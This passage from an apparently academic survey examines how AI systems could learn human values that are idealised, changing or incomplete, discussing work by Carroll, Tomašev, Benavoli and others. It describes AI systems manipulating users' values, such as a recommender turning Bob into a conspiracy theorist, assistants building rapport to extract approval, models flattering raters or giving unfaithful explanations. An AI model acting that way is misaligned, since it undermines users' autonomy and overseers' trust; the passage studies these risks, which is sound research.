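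### Why idealise at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, raises the more basic problem that it is unclear why subjectivists prefer idealised responses to actual ones. It makes sense to check the batteries in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch determined the correct time, you wouldn't have this reason to check the batteries. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the second position, because if a person's responses make things valuable, there is no independent truth that better responses could track.

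A subjectivist might answer that theories with idealisation give more plausible results. Enoch replies that countless theories could be made to fit our judgements, so a theory needs some other support. The subjectivist might instead point out that we trust our judgements more when we are well informed. Enoch thinks the best explanation for this is that we believe, at least implicitly, in values that exist independently of us. He concedes that his objection doesn't defeat a revisionary subjectivist, who admits that ordinary thought contains this belief and proposes to do without it. Sobel observes that many leading subjectivists are of this kind.

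Sobel also gives his own reason to idealise, which is that accurate information makes people's desires respond to the options themselves. If Ines wants the job only because she falsely imagines it as exciting, she doesn't, in a sense, want the job as it really is. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers make sure that the taster is equally hungry for each flavour, and they vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste affects the first. They can do this without knowing which flavour she ought to like. He also argues that people don't feel alienated from their better-informed desires, which is why visitors ask locals where to eat.

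Enoch rejects this defence in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He returns to the observation that theorists who base value on our responses rarely count all our actual responses. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory.

Sobel's defence gives subjectivists a reason to tell Ines what life in the city is like, but much less reason to expect a single answer. The ice cream testers vary the order because they assume that the taster has a settled preference that toothpaste might hide. When Ines hears arguments A and B, neither order is obviously free of such distortion.

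In his later paper, Sobel asks what distinguishes a good idealisation from an arbitrary one. A subjectivist's procedure must not assume that some goods are worthier of desire than others. A rule that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays would meet that condition, so he adds that the procedure should reveal the person's "genuine concerns". This excludes the Tuesday rule, but it requires that the genuine concerns already exist for the procedure to reveal, which Carlsmith doubts.

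### Too many ideal selves

In *Too many cooks* (*Synthese*, 2022), Horne argues that idealisation usually produces many ideal selves with no common way to compare their advice. His example is Greenie, who wants health, stimulating work and good relationships and cares intensely about the environment. Her ideal self might be a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or an investor in green technology in Brussels. Horne thinks that a subjectivist can't even exclude the life of an eco-terrorist, if Greenie would find it meaningful and her desires would form a consistent whole.

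Perhaps a single ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, but she might then find several equally attractive and give no definite advice. If no single self could, Greenie has several ideal advisers instead, and some will be appalled by others. Horne considers whether she should follow the ideal self closest to her present self, but objects that closeness can be measured in many ways and that people idealise because their present selves may be badly mistaken. Each ideal self is Greenie with full information and no errors of reasoning, so he thinks none has a better claim to be her.

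He also considers having the ideal selves vote, perhaps with a Borda count. He is fairly confident that some voting rule could produce a winner. But Greenie could hardly ever work out the result, and even if she did, it might not motivate her, because the selves that voted for an option might have had incompatible reasons. This would break the link between a person's reasons and her motives that makes subjectivism attractive.

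Horne's own solution lets the actual Greenie choose. We imagine that she knows all her possible ideal selves and picks one as a trustee for her life. She should then do what that self would want her to do. Horne sees nothing wrong with letting her decide, even though her ignorance and inconsistency made idealisation necessary, because idealisation has already removed the badly informed and incoherent options. She cannot switch trustees whenever she likes, because once she has committed to marine biology, any later ideal self has to develop from a starting point that includes that commitment.

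Horne and Carlsmith both give the actual person a say, but Horne relies on a choice she would make in an impossible situation. He acknowledges that his solution works only if her response to that situation would be determinate. Greenie might choose whichever of the biologist and the investor she met first, and then the original problem would return. If her response is determinate, a machine could in principle predict it and act on it. On Carlsmith's view, even a perfect prediction would be only one more piece of advice for her.

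### What moral realism would change

A moral realist can accept Enoch's watch analogy and treat reflection as a way of finding an independent truth. Enoch, whom Manne and Sobel quote, calls his own position Robust Realism and holds that there are normative truths over and above any facts about the natural world. If one of these truths is that duties to family come before personal ambitions, the Ines who ended at 0.625 is closer to it than the Ines who ended at 0.375, whichever order felt more natural.

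Realism could therefore supply a right answer when a person's psychology doesn't, but the answer would be about what is valuable, not what Ines values. Her choices would help a machine find it only if her judgements tended to match the moral truth, and observing her more closely would not show whether they did. If every idealised version of Ines wanted the city, idealising subjectivism would imply that the city was good for her, while realism would allow that they were all wrong. A machine that discovered the moral truth would have a definite objective even if Ines had no determinate value function, though she might reject that objective.

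Realism would not necessarily settle every choice either. Horne notes that realists commonly think several lives can be equally permissible, or so different that none is better than the others. Moral truths would rule out some of Greenie's lives, including the eco-terrorist's, but might not determine whether she should study fish or finance.

Some Kantian philosophers hope for agreement without independent values, arguing that any agent who reasoned well enough would come to want to act morally, whatever she wanted at first. Sobel doubts this because he thinks immorality seems mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent, so a cruel person could reason perfectly and remain cruel. If the Kantians are right, every idealised version of every person would agree about morality, but Ines could still be free to live in either place.

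### Acting where the ideal selves agree

If a person's ideal selves disagree, a machine could limit itself to acting on what all the reasonable ones would want. Yudkowsky's rule of acting where extrapolations converge is a version of this. The machine would need to keep a set of utility functions instead of picking one. Carlsmith thinks the approach could preserve much of what people want from idealisation. For example, hardly any plausible version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for her even if her ideal selves agreed on little else.

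Agreement about what to avoid can leave most choices open. Suppose three ideal versions of Ines rank four options. The first prefers the city, then home, the village and bankruptcy. The second prefers home, then the city, the village and bankruptcy. The third prefers the village, then home, the city and bankruptcy. They agree on three of the six pairs, because all of them rank bankruptcy below each of the other options. A machine could use this agreement to protect Ines from bankruptcy, but not to advise her where to live.

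Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of ideal selves grows. Suppose each self has an independent 90% chance of giving a particular answer to some question. Ten selves would all give it about 35% of the time, and fifty would do so about 0.5% of the time. But ideal selves wouldn't be independent, because they would all develop from the same person, so they might agree much more often. A designer could accept near-unanimity, but she would have to decide how much dissent to tolerate and how to count selves that differ only slightly.

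The result depends heavily on which idealisations count as "reasonable". If head injuries counted, some version of Ines might want almost anything, and no value would be shared by all the versions. If only one procedure counted, agreement would be automatic. Somebody has to decide whether the egoist novel is on the reading list, and Carlsmith's circularity problem applies to that decision too. The problem is less serious here than for a theory that needs one correct procedure, because agreement that holds across several different lists doesn't depend on any one of them. The versions could still agree because they share an error, such as a persuasive idea that anyone who thinks for long enough comes to accept. A realist can call that an error, but a subjectivist may have no grounds for doing so.

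Ideal selves who disagree about an outcome may still agree about who should decide. The three versions of Ines could all want her to choose for herself after hearing each of their views. That would give the machine something definite to do: inform her and leave the choice to her. But they might disagree about this too, since an ideal Ines who thought that leaving her father would ruin her life might want the machine to stop her.

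## What happens when values change and the AI can change them?

A person's values can be definite today and still change by next month. Even an AI that knew them perfectly would have to choose whether to serve the old values or the new ones, and the choice is harder if its own actions helped cause the change.

### A changed mind or an inconsistent one?

People's moral judgements can shift within two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, such as the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life the transplant would add and the number of violent crimes the patient had committed. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over at most two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the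 layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

On average, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when a pair was a close call by their own standards, and people who took more of the facts into account were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts that someone with fixed values who makes random slips would also switch more often on close calls.

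A simple measure of consistency doesn't distinguish a change of mind from wavering or from having no settled view. Suppose Ines chooses between patients A and B twice in each of five sessions. If she picks A in the first four sessions and B both times in the fifth, she may have changed her mind. If she instead picks B only once in the second session and once in the fourth, she was probably wavering. Her consistency is 80% either way. She may also have no settled view of this pair, in which case neither answer is a mistake.

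To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often a person's models from two sessions agreed about new pairs, beyond chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). Random slips at a constant rate would lower agreement equally whatever the gap, so some people probably did start to decide differently.

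People who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, but it is harder to say why. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer should prefer their early answers. Or judging hundreds of pairs may have taught them what mattered most to them, in which case the late answers are better. The choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend asking people for their reasons.

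Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For the least stable group, the network's errors usually grew as the training data aged. These changes occurred over a few days, in imaginary decisions made by members of the public, and values could move much further over decades.

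### Putting the person inside the model

Someone with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues use this case to ask which of her preferences the assistant should serve. They add that an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, even though her earlier self would be horrified by the result.

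To analyse such cases, they extend the MDP to a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which adds a set Θ of the person's possible states of mind to the usual states of the world and actions. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as her beliefs and moods. Each state of mind θ has its own reward function. The transition function gives the probability of the person's next state of mind as well as the next state of the world, so an action can change both.

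Each reward function scores every step, including steps taken while the person is in a different state of mind. So Ines at thirty can have a view on what a machine should do for her at forty, and Ines at forty can disagree. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reachable reward function, meaning every one the person could come to have under some policy of the AI.

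In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. Bob scores the actions differently in each state.

| Action | Natural Bob's score | Conspiracy theorist's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show him the theories | −100 | 100 |

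The best policy by natural Bob's scores is never to show him the theories, even if he has come to believe them, while the best policy by the conspiracy theorist's scores is always to show them. No policy is best by both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's values at the time, and Bob starts in his natural state. The first showing scores −100. Every later showing scores 100, because Bob is by then a conspiracy theorist. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for doing nothing. From the third step on, influencing Bob scores higher than doing nothing, and the lead grows by 90 with each further step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue roughly this objective, because each click they count reflects the user's values when he clicks.

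The calculation adds natural Bob's points to the conspiracy theorist's, so its result depends on the choice of scale, as the advice to Ines about the risky move did. If we multiply natural Bob's scores by ten, doing nothing scores 100 a step, while influence loses 1,000 points at the start and scores 100 a step afterwards, so its total is always lower. Natural Bob could exaggerate his dislike to protect himself, but the conspiracy theorist could exaggerate in reply. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists disagree about whether anyone can compare a person's selves in this way.

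A different story can also change which answer seems right. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, including for times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would think better of the trainer than of the AI that shows Bob conspiracy theories. If influence is wrong for Bob and right for Diana, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right. Even learning the reward function of every possible self perfectly would therefore not be enough to determine what an AI should do.

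A DR-MDP may leave out some of Bob's and Diana's values. In this model, a self can object to what the AI does but can't directly object to having its values changed. Diana might welcome the change in her values, while Bob might dread the change in his. Carroll and colleagues accept that a richer model should include such attitudes. But Bob's attitude to becoming a conspiracy theorist could change once he became one, so the designer would still have to decide when to ask him.

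### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. In the table, R(θ, t) is the reward for step t as judged from state of mind θ. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end, and θ* is one the designer picks. V(θ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged from θ. Where the formula is a sum, the AI maximises its expected value.

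| Objective | Formula | Motivation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It can pay to turn people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI gains by changing the judge |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | If later changes of mind don't count, the AI should have no reason to cause them | It can entrench the starting values, and it can still reward influence |
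| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, t) | People should be judged by the values they would have developed without the AI | It can't aim for anything better than those values, and it can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the person's states of mind as likely as if the AI did nothing | Rule out influence first, then serve the person at each moment | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
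| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t), separately at each step | An AI that ignores the future can't gain by changing future rewards | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t) | One state of mind is the right judge | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, doing nothing) for every θ, and no other such policy is better for one θ and at least as good for the rest | Influence is acceptable if every self prefers the result to having no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

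The "UD" in the last name stands for "unambiguously desirable". Carroll and colleagues place CEV under privileged reward. They compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback to final reward, because raters judge a response after they have read it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Under final reward, Bob's AI would show him the theories even if there were only one step. He would judge that step afterwards, as a conspiracy theorist, and give it 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

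### Lock-in and the would-be poet

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his natural state and wanted the AI to stop, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his values every year might not free him, because the AI would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would ask for more theories.

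They also give the more ordinary example of a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from a client who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when the client, left to himself, would have begun to question them.

An AI that serves only a person's initial values may still change those values. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to hate it. By his initial values, the best policy is still to push him into poetry and keep him there. As a poet he would score each further step at −10, but the AI would keep him writing however low that score was.

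Under real-time reward, the AI leaves Derek alone because his later misery counts. This avoids the harm that initial reward does to him, but real-time reward harms Bob in a way that initial reward does not. Someone who thinks that great poetry is worth an unhappy life might reject this verdict on Derek. More data about his two reward functions wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what matters in a life.

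### Planning further ahead

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. Designers might hope to remove such incentives by changing how far ahead the AI plans.

A theorem shows why long horizons are dangerous when an AI maximizes real-time reward. In a finite, deterministic world, a person has two possible reward functions, and one action can permanently switch her from her original function to the other. If the AI can obtain a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it could without switching, then every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

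The reason is that the loss from influence is limited while the benefit keeps accumulating. If changing Ines loses 1,000 points at the start and afterwards raises the reward from 5 to 5.1 a step, the gain offsets the loss after 10,000 steps and exceeds it from then on. This eventually happens even if her initial objection is enormous and the later improvement is tiny. The result depends on adding up rewards from different selves, so it has the same problem with scales as Bob's case.

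Short planning horizons prevent influence that takes many steps, but they make other kinds more attractive. Clickbait, for example, gives readers something they enjoy immediately but leaves them disillusioned with the site's later recommendations. An AI that plans one step ahead will offer it to anyone who isn't disillusioned yet, while an AI with a longer horizon has a reason not to, because it takes the later losses into account. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people.

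### Why the safest advice is often to do nothing

Under ParetoUD, any possible self can veto a policy. Each time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total falls by 110 compared with doing nothing, so both versions of Bob accept only the policy of never showing him any. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for five examples. In four of them, the best policy under ParetoUD is to do nothing, if we count ordinary news as the default for the clickbait site. Under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing is the best policy in all five.

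The exception under ParetoUD is Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three and so drink two. Every version of Charlie, including the anxious ones, rates this at least as highly as being left alone, so ParetoUD permits it. Carroll and colleagues say the result is hard to assess. Charlie reaches his original target, but he now worries about missing a higher one.

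The veto extends to every self that some policy could produce, including selves the AI will never produce, so an AI that became better at changing people would, strangely, have fewer permitted ways to help them. Suppose an AI becomes able to persuade Ines to hate her father. The Ines who hated him would object to the AI helping him, so ParetoUD would forbid the help even if the AI did not intend to persuade her.

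Doing nothing is also less neutral than it may seem. A recommender system has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as the default is somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a reference point for the cautious robot in Lavaland raised a similar difficulty. People also change when an AI leaves them alone, sometimes for the worse, and tutors and therapists have to influence people to be useful.

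Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that sometimes do very little or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat people who change.

### Serving human values, whatever they are

A designer could avoid choosing a reward function by telling an AI to serve human values, whatever they turn out to be. The AI would then have good reason to study what people value, and it would find that their values depend partly on upbringing, education, culture and the media, all of which it can affect. It could therefore satisfy the instruction either by giving people what they value or by influencing them to value what already exists.

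Suppose Ines values life in the city at 10 and life at home at 6. Helping her move to the city has an 80% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the AI could reliably persuade her to value life at home at 10, it would achieve a value of 10 without helping her move.

People often argue that intelligent agents protect their goals. An agent that wants to save lives will refuse a change that would make it indifferent to them, because it judges the change by its current goal. This doesn't protect Ines, because the AI's goal of serving whatever she values is the same before and after it persuades her. Similarly, a shop that aims to stock whatever its customers want keeps that aim when its own advertising changes what they want.

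Whether the AI gains by persuading Ines depends on which values "whatever they are" refers to. If it refers to her present values, the AI has the initial-reward objective, which risks lock-in. If it refers to the values she will have when she lives with the result, the AI has an influence incentive. Her dislike of manipulation restrains the AI only if her present values count, because an AI that served her later values could also persuade her to stop minding manipulation.

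The instruction could instead refer to the values people would have if no AI had influenced them. This standard is easiest to apply to the crudest methods of influence, such as terrifying people or getting them addicted to something, because those do recognisable damage. Otherwise it is hard to apply. Every upbringing shapes a child's values, so there are no untouched values for the AI to leave in place. Once AI systems are involved in most of what people do, it may be impossible to work out what people would have valued without them.

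The values that people held just before such systems arrived would be easier to identify, because people left so many records. But those people had hardly thought about the technologies that came later, so their views on those technologies would be a poor guide. An AI could also average people's values over a long period, which would slow but not stop any drift the AI caused.

The argument doesn't show how much an AI could change anyone's values. Some values are partly biological, and almost no amount of persuasion would make Ines content to go hungry. The instruction would constrain the AI firmly on such matters and leave it free on others, but nobody knows where the boundary is.

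### Assistants that hold people back

An AI can also affect people's values without an incentive to do so. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistants don't maximise anything. Each one keeps a model of its user based on her past values, and its conversation shifts her values towards that model.

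The simulation has 1,000 people and normally runs for 10,000 steps. Sixty numbers represent each person's values, 40 for matters that concern the whole society and 20 for matters that concern her own group. Another 60 numbers represent the values that best suit current conditions, and these drift by 0.002 per step. At each step, a person's values move 5% of the way towards the best-suited values, 5% of the way towards the average of her acquaintances' values and 10% of the way towards her assistant's estimate of them, with a little random variation. The assistant moves its estimate 10% of the way towards her actual values. The closer a person's values are to the best-suited values, the better off she is.

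Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull "alignment strength", although it measures influence over the user. In their simulations, a stronger pull left people further behind changing conditions and worse off. For one person and one assistant, with conditions changing at a constant speed in one direction, they derive a formula for the delay, which we can write as

steps behind = (pull + assistant's learning rate) / (assistant's learning rate × person's rate of adapting).

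A person who adapts at 0.05 per step with no assistant pulling on her is 20 steps behind. With the standard pull of 0.1 and learning rate of 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, and raising the pull to 0.5 puts her 120 steps behind. If the assistant's learning rate also rises to 0.5, the delay falls back to 40 steps because the assistant's picture of her is more up to date.

They also tested sudden changes in conditions. After a very large change, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 soon recovered, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted but kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In the model, people rely on an assistant when its estimate of their values is close to their actual values. The two were still close because both were out of date in the same way.

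The effect compounds if conditions partly depend on what people value, as when institutions respond to public opinion. Suppose institutions move towards the average person's values at the same rate as people adapt to conditions. With no pull from assistants, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures would otherwise produce. The fraction falls to a third with the standard pull and to a seventh with a pull of 0.5.

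Some of these results follow almost directly from the assumptions. People in the model can tell which values suit their conditions, and the assistant only ever pulls them back towards their earlier values. A stronger pull could hardly help them, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, any increase in it makes things worse. The model also assumes that people's values should follow every change in conditions. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an attachment to older values might protect people from a harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights.

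The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull whenever the user's values fall behind current conditions. In the simulation this frees her, and it works better if the assistant also updates its picture of her more quickly. But the assistant has to know which values suit current conditions. The simulation supplies this information, while a real assistant would need a substitute. Ines also might not agree that her values should suit her conditions.

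The simulation can't be used to estimate how strongly real assistants influence people, but it does show that lock-in doesn't require an influence incentive. The assistants gain nothing by holding people back. They do so only because their pictures of what people value are out of date. A designer who removed every influence incentive from an AI's objective could still build one that kept people as they were.

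### When the words change their meaning

*The Specification Trap* argues that deploying an AI can change what value terms mean as well as what people value. Suppose designers train an assistant to get a user's consent before it does anything important, taking consent to mean explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of users' lives and builds emotional rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist. Users then approve things they would never have approved without the relationship. On this account, the concept of consent has split into explicit approval, which the assistant gets, and a choice free from manipulation, which it might not get.

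The paper treats transparency the same way. An AI trained to explain itself clearly may learn to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The paper argues that in both cases the distinction didn't exist when the designers encoded the value, and that retraining on new preference data wouldn't help because people would express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

The mechanism in the consent example is plausible, since it is another influence incentive. The claim that the distinction between approval and free choice is new is harder to accept. Contract law has long let people escape agreements obtained through undue influence, often by someone who exploited their trust. The designers in the example used a definition that left out this existing distinction.

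How to interpret the case depends on what people would have said about it before anyone deployed the assistant. If they would have denied that it was real consent, their value was already settled and the training failed to recover it. If they would have called it consent then but would deny it now, their value has changed. If they would have had no view, the training had nothing yet to capture. Only this last possibility counts against priority, and the example is consistent with all three.

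Retraining could also achieve more than the paper allows. A shared vocabulary would limit the data only until somebody noticed the distinction between the two kinds of transparency, because they could then ask people to judge each kind separately. Raters may find it hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful, but that is because they lack evidence.

The paper says the danger is closure, its term for the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs. The AI that keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist and the assistants with outdated pictures of their users show why a specification shouldn't freeze or fall behind. But an AI that keeps learning from its users also learns from people it has already influenced. If users who have come to trust their assistant revise its definition of consent, they may decide that explicit approval was always enough.

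## Can an AI represent values that leave some choices unranked?

Even if Ines's values never changed, they might not rank every pair of options. Suppose she has two job offers, job A in the city and job B in her home town, and after months of thought she prefers neither. We can test whether she finds them equally good by adding a small raise to job A. Call the improved offer A+. She prefers A+ to A, so if A and B were equally good to her, she should prefer A+ to B as well. But she still has no preference between A+ and B, so she doesn't find A and B equally good. Her preferences are incomplete, which means that they leave some pairs unranked without treating them as equal.

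Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) trace it to the 1950s and illustrate it with Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Raz's version is about which career is better, whereas the version about Ines is about what she prefers. Ines may firmly prefer one career even if it is reasonable to prefer either.

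*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of completeness, which is that "people, in the end, make choices". Ines will take one of the jobs, but she may pick it only because the deadline has arrived, and then her choice doesn't reveal a preference. Adding a small raise to a job she didn't pick would be more informative, because she would switch for it if she were indifferent.

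### Four explanations

Ines may not know enough. With more information about the jobs, or about herself, she might see that B is better for her than A by more than the raise is worth. On this explanation, a complete ranking exists, and the difficulty is recovering it.

The word "better" may also be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we count their hairs. The philosopher John Broome thinks hard comparisons are like this. On his view, one of the jobs is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Several complete rankings would then be acceptable ways of making Ines's values precise, so her values wouldn't determine a unique ranking. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument can't distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from a real failure of comparison.

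Third, the options may fail to compare. It is then false that A is better, false that B is better and false that they are equal, and no other comparison holds between them. Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, although Andersson and Hsieh reserve "incomparable" for this case and use "incommensurable" more broadly.

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang proposes instead that the options stand in a fourth relation, called being "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. To argue that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If a small difference in one respect can't make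 two comparable people incomparable, he is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. Andersson replies in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that the premise about small differences may assume what Chang needs to prove.

The explanations have different consequences for a machine that advises Ines. More research could help if she is ignorant, but it can't supply a ranking if her values don't contain one. On Chang's view, Ines could be justified in choosing either job if the two were on a par, but not if they were incomparable. Yet she would give the machine the same pattern of answers in all four cases.

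### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may be unable to compare some options, and suggested that utility might then have several dimensions, but they didn't develop the idea. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory that drops completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. He called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Aumann still looked for a single function that agrees with every preference the person does have.

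Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of functions U instead. A person finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q exactly when every function in the set agrees:

E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

They prove that such a set exists for any transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened continuity condition, as long as the outcomes meet a technical requirement, which any finite list of outcomes does. The set is unique in the sense that two sets can represent the same ranking only if they become identical once we add to each all positive multiples and sums of its members, all constants, and the limits of these. Incomplete preferences can therefore be definite, because there can be a fact about which pairs Ines ranks even though no single function represents her preferences.

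Suppose one function, u1, gives more weight to her work and another, u2, gives more weight to her family, while both count money.

| | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| u2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so the set does too. They rank B differently relative to A and A+, so the set leaves B unranked against both. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

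The average rates A and B as equally good and ranks A+ above B, but Ines does neither. Other weights don't solve the problem, because A+ beats B if u1's weight is above one quarter, and B beats A+ if it is below. Rescaling one function can also reverse the result, as it did with the advice about the risky move, but it doesn't change how the set ranks the jobs. The average does agree with her one real preference, for A+ over A, so it is the kind of function Aumann wanted. But as Dubra and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the person's incomplete ranking from such a function.

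Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI with complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent, might steer people towards particular careers before they have formed any preference between those careers.

A learner could instead give each function a 50% chance of being Ines's true utility function. Its expected scores would equal the averages, so it would recommend A+ unless it could first find out which function was hers. But as with her attitude to risk, there may be nothing to find out, because if her preferences are incomplete, neither function is the true one. The set of rewards that Lazzati and Metelli infer from limited data has a similar form, but it should shrink as evidence arrives, while Ines's set would stay the same even if the learner had complete information about her.

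### What forced answers hide

Developers usually train language models on comparisons in which people must pick one of two answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine what happens when a person with two utility functions has to make such choices. They assume that she averages the functions in her head, with weights that vary from one choice to the next.

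Suppose the weight Ines puts on u1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She then picks A over B half the time, A+ over B three quarters of the time, and A+ over A every time. A program that assumes one utility function would interpret her changes of mind as mistakes. A careful modeller could notice the problem in this example, because under the Bradley–Terry model the first two rates imply that she should pick A+ over A only three quarters of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when the weights vary only a little, she looks like someone with a single utility function who makes more mistakes when her two functions conflict.

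This affects whether a machine defers to the person. In one version of the assistance game, a machine that is certain of a person's utility function and thinks she makes mistakes never does best by letting her decide. The person in this case has made no mistakes, and looks unreliable only because of the questions she was asked.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are flawed from the start and that people should be able to answer that they can't compare two options. That would improve the data, but the answer would still be ambiguous because tired or badly informed people would give it too.

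### Acting on the set

A machine that represents Ines's values with a set still has to act. It could choose any option that the set doesn't unanimously rank below another. The set unanimously ranks A below A+, so the machine may choose A+ or B. The economist Amartya Sen calls this maximisation. Optimisation, by contrast, requires an option at least as good as every alternative, and none of the three jobs meets that standard. Sen's rule is more permissive than ParetoUD, which also required a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function.

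Another possibility is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for A+, so the machine picks A+. As with the cautious robot in Lavaland, the result depends on where each function has its zero. Adding 3 to every score in u1 would switch the choice to B. The rule also compares every pair, including those she left unranked.

The machine could also ask Ines. Benavoli and colleagues extend the assistance game to a person with several utility functions, where the machine can carry out a plan, do nothing, or let her decide. They prove that if she makes no mistakes, the machine never does worse on all her utility functions by letting her decide. Their proof assumes that she approves a plan only if it is better than the status quo, so she rejects any plan she doesn't rank against it. If the machine proposes A+ when Ines has job B, or B when she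 has A+, she keeps the job she has. This rule protects her from changes she doesn't want, but it also makes her final job depend on which one she had first.

Ines might instead choose when the machine asks. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can create reasons for one of them by committing to it. The machine should then record Ines's answer as a new commitment, not as evidence of an earlier preference.

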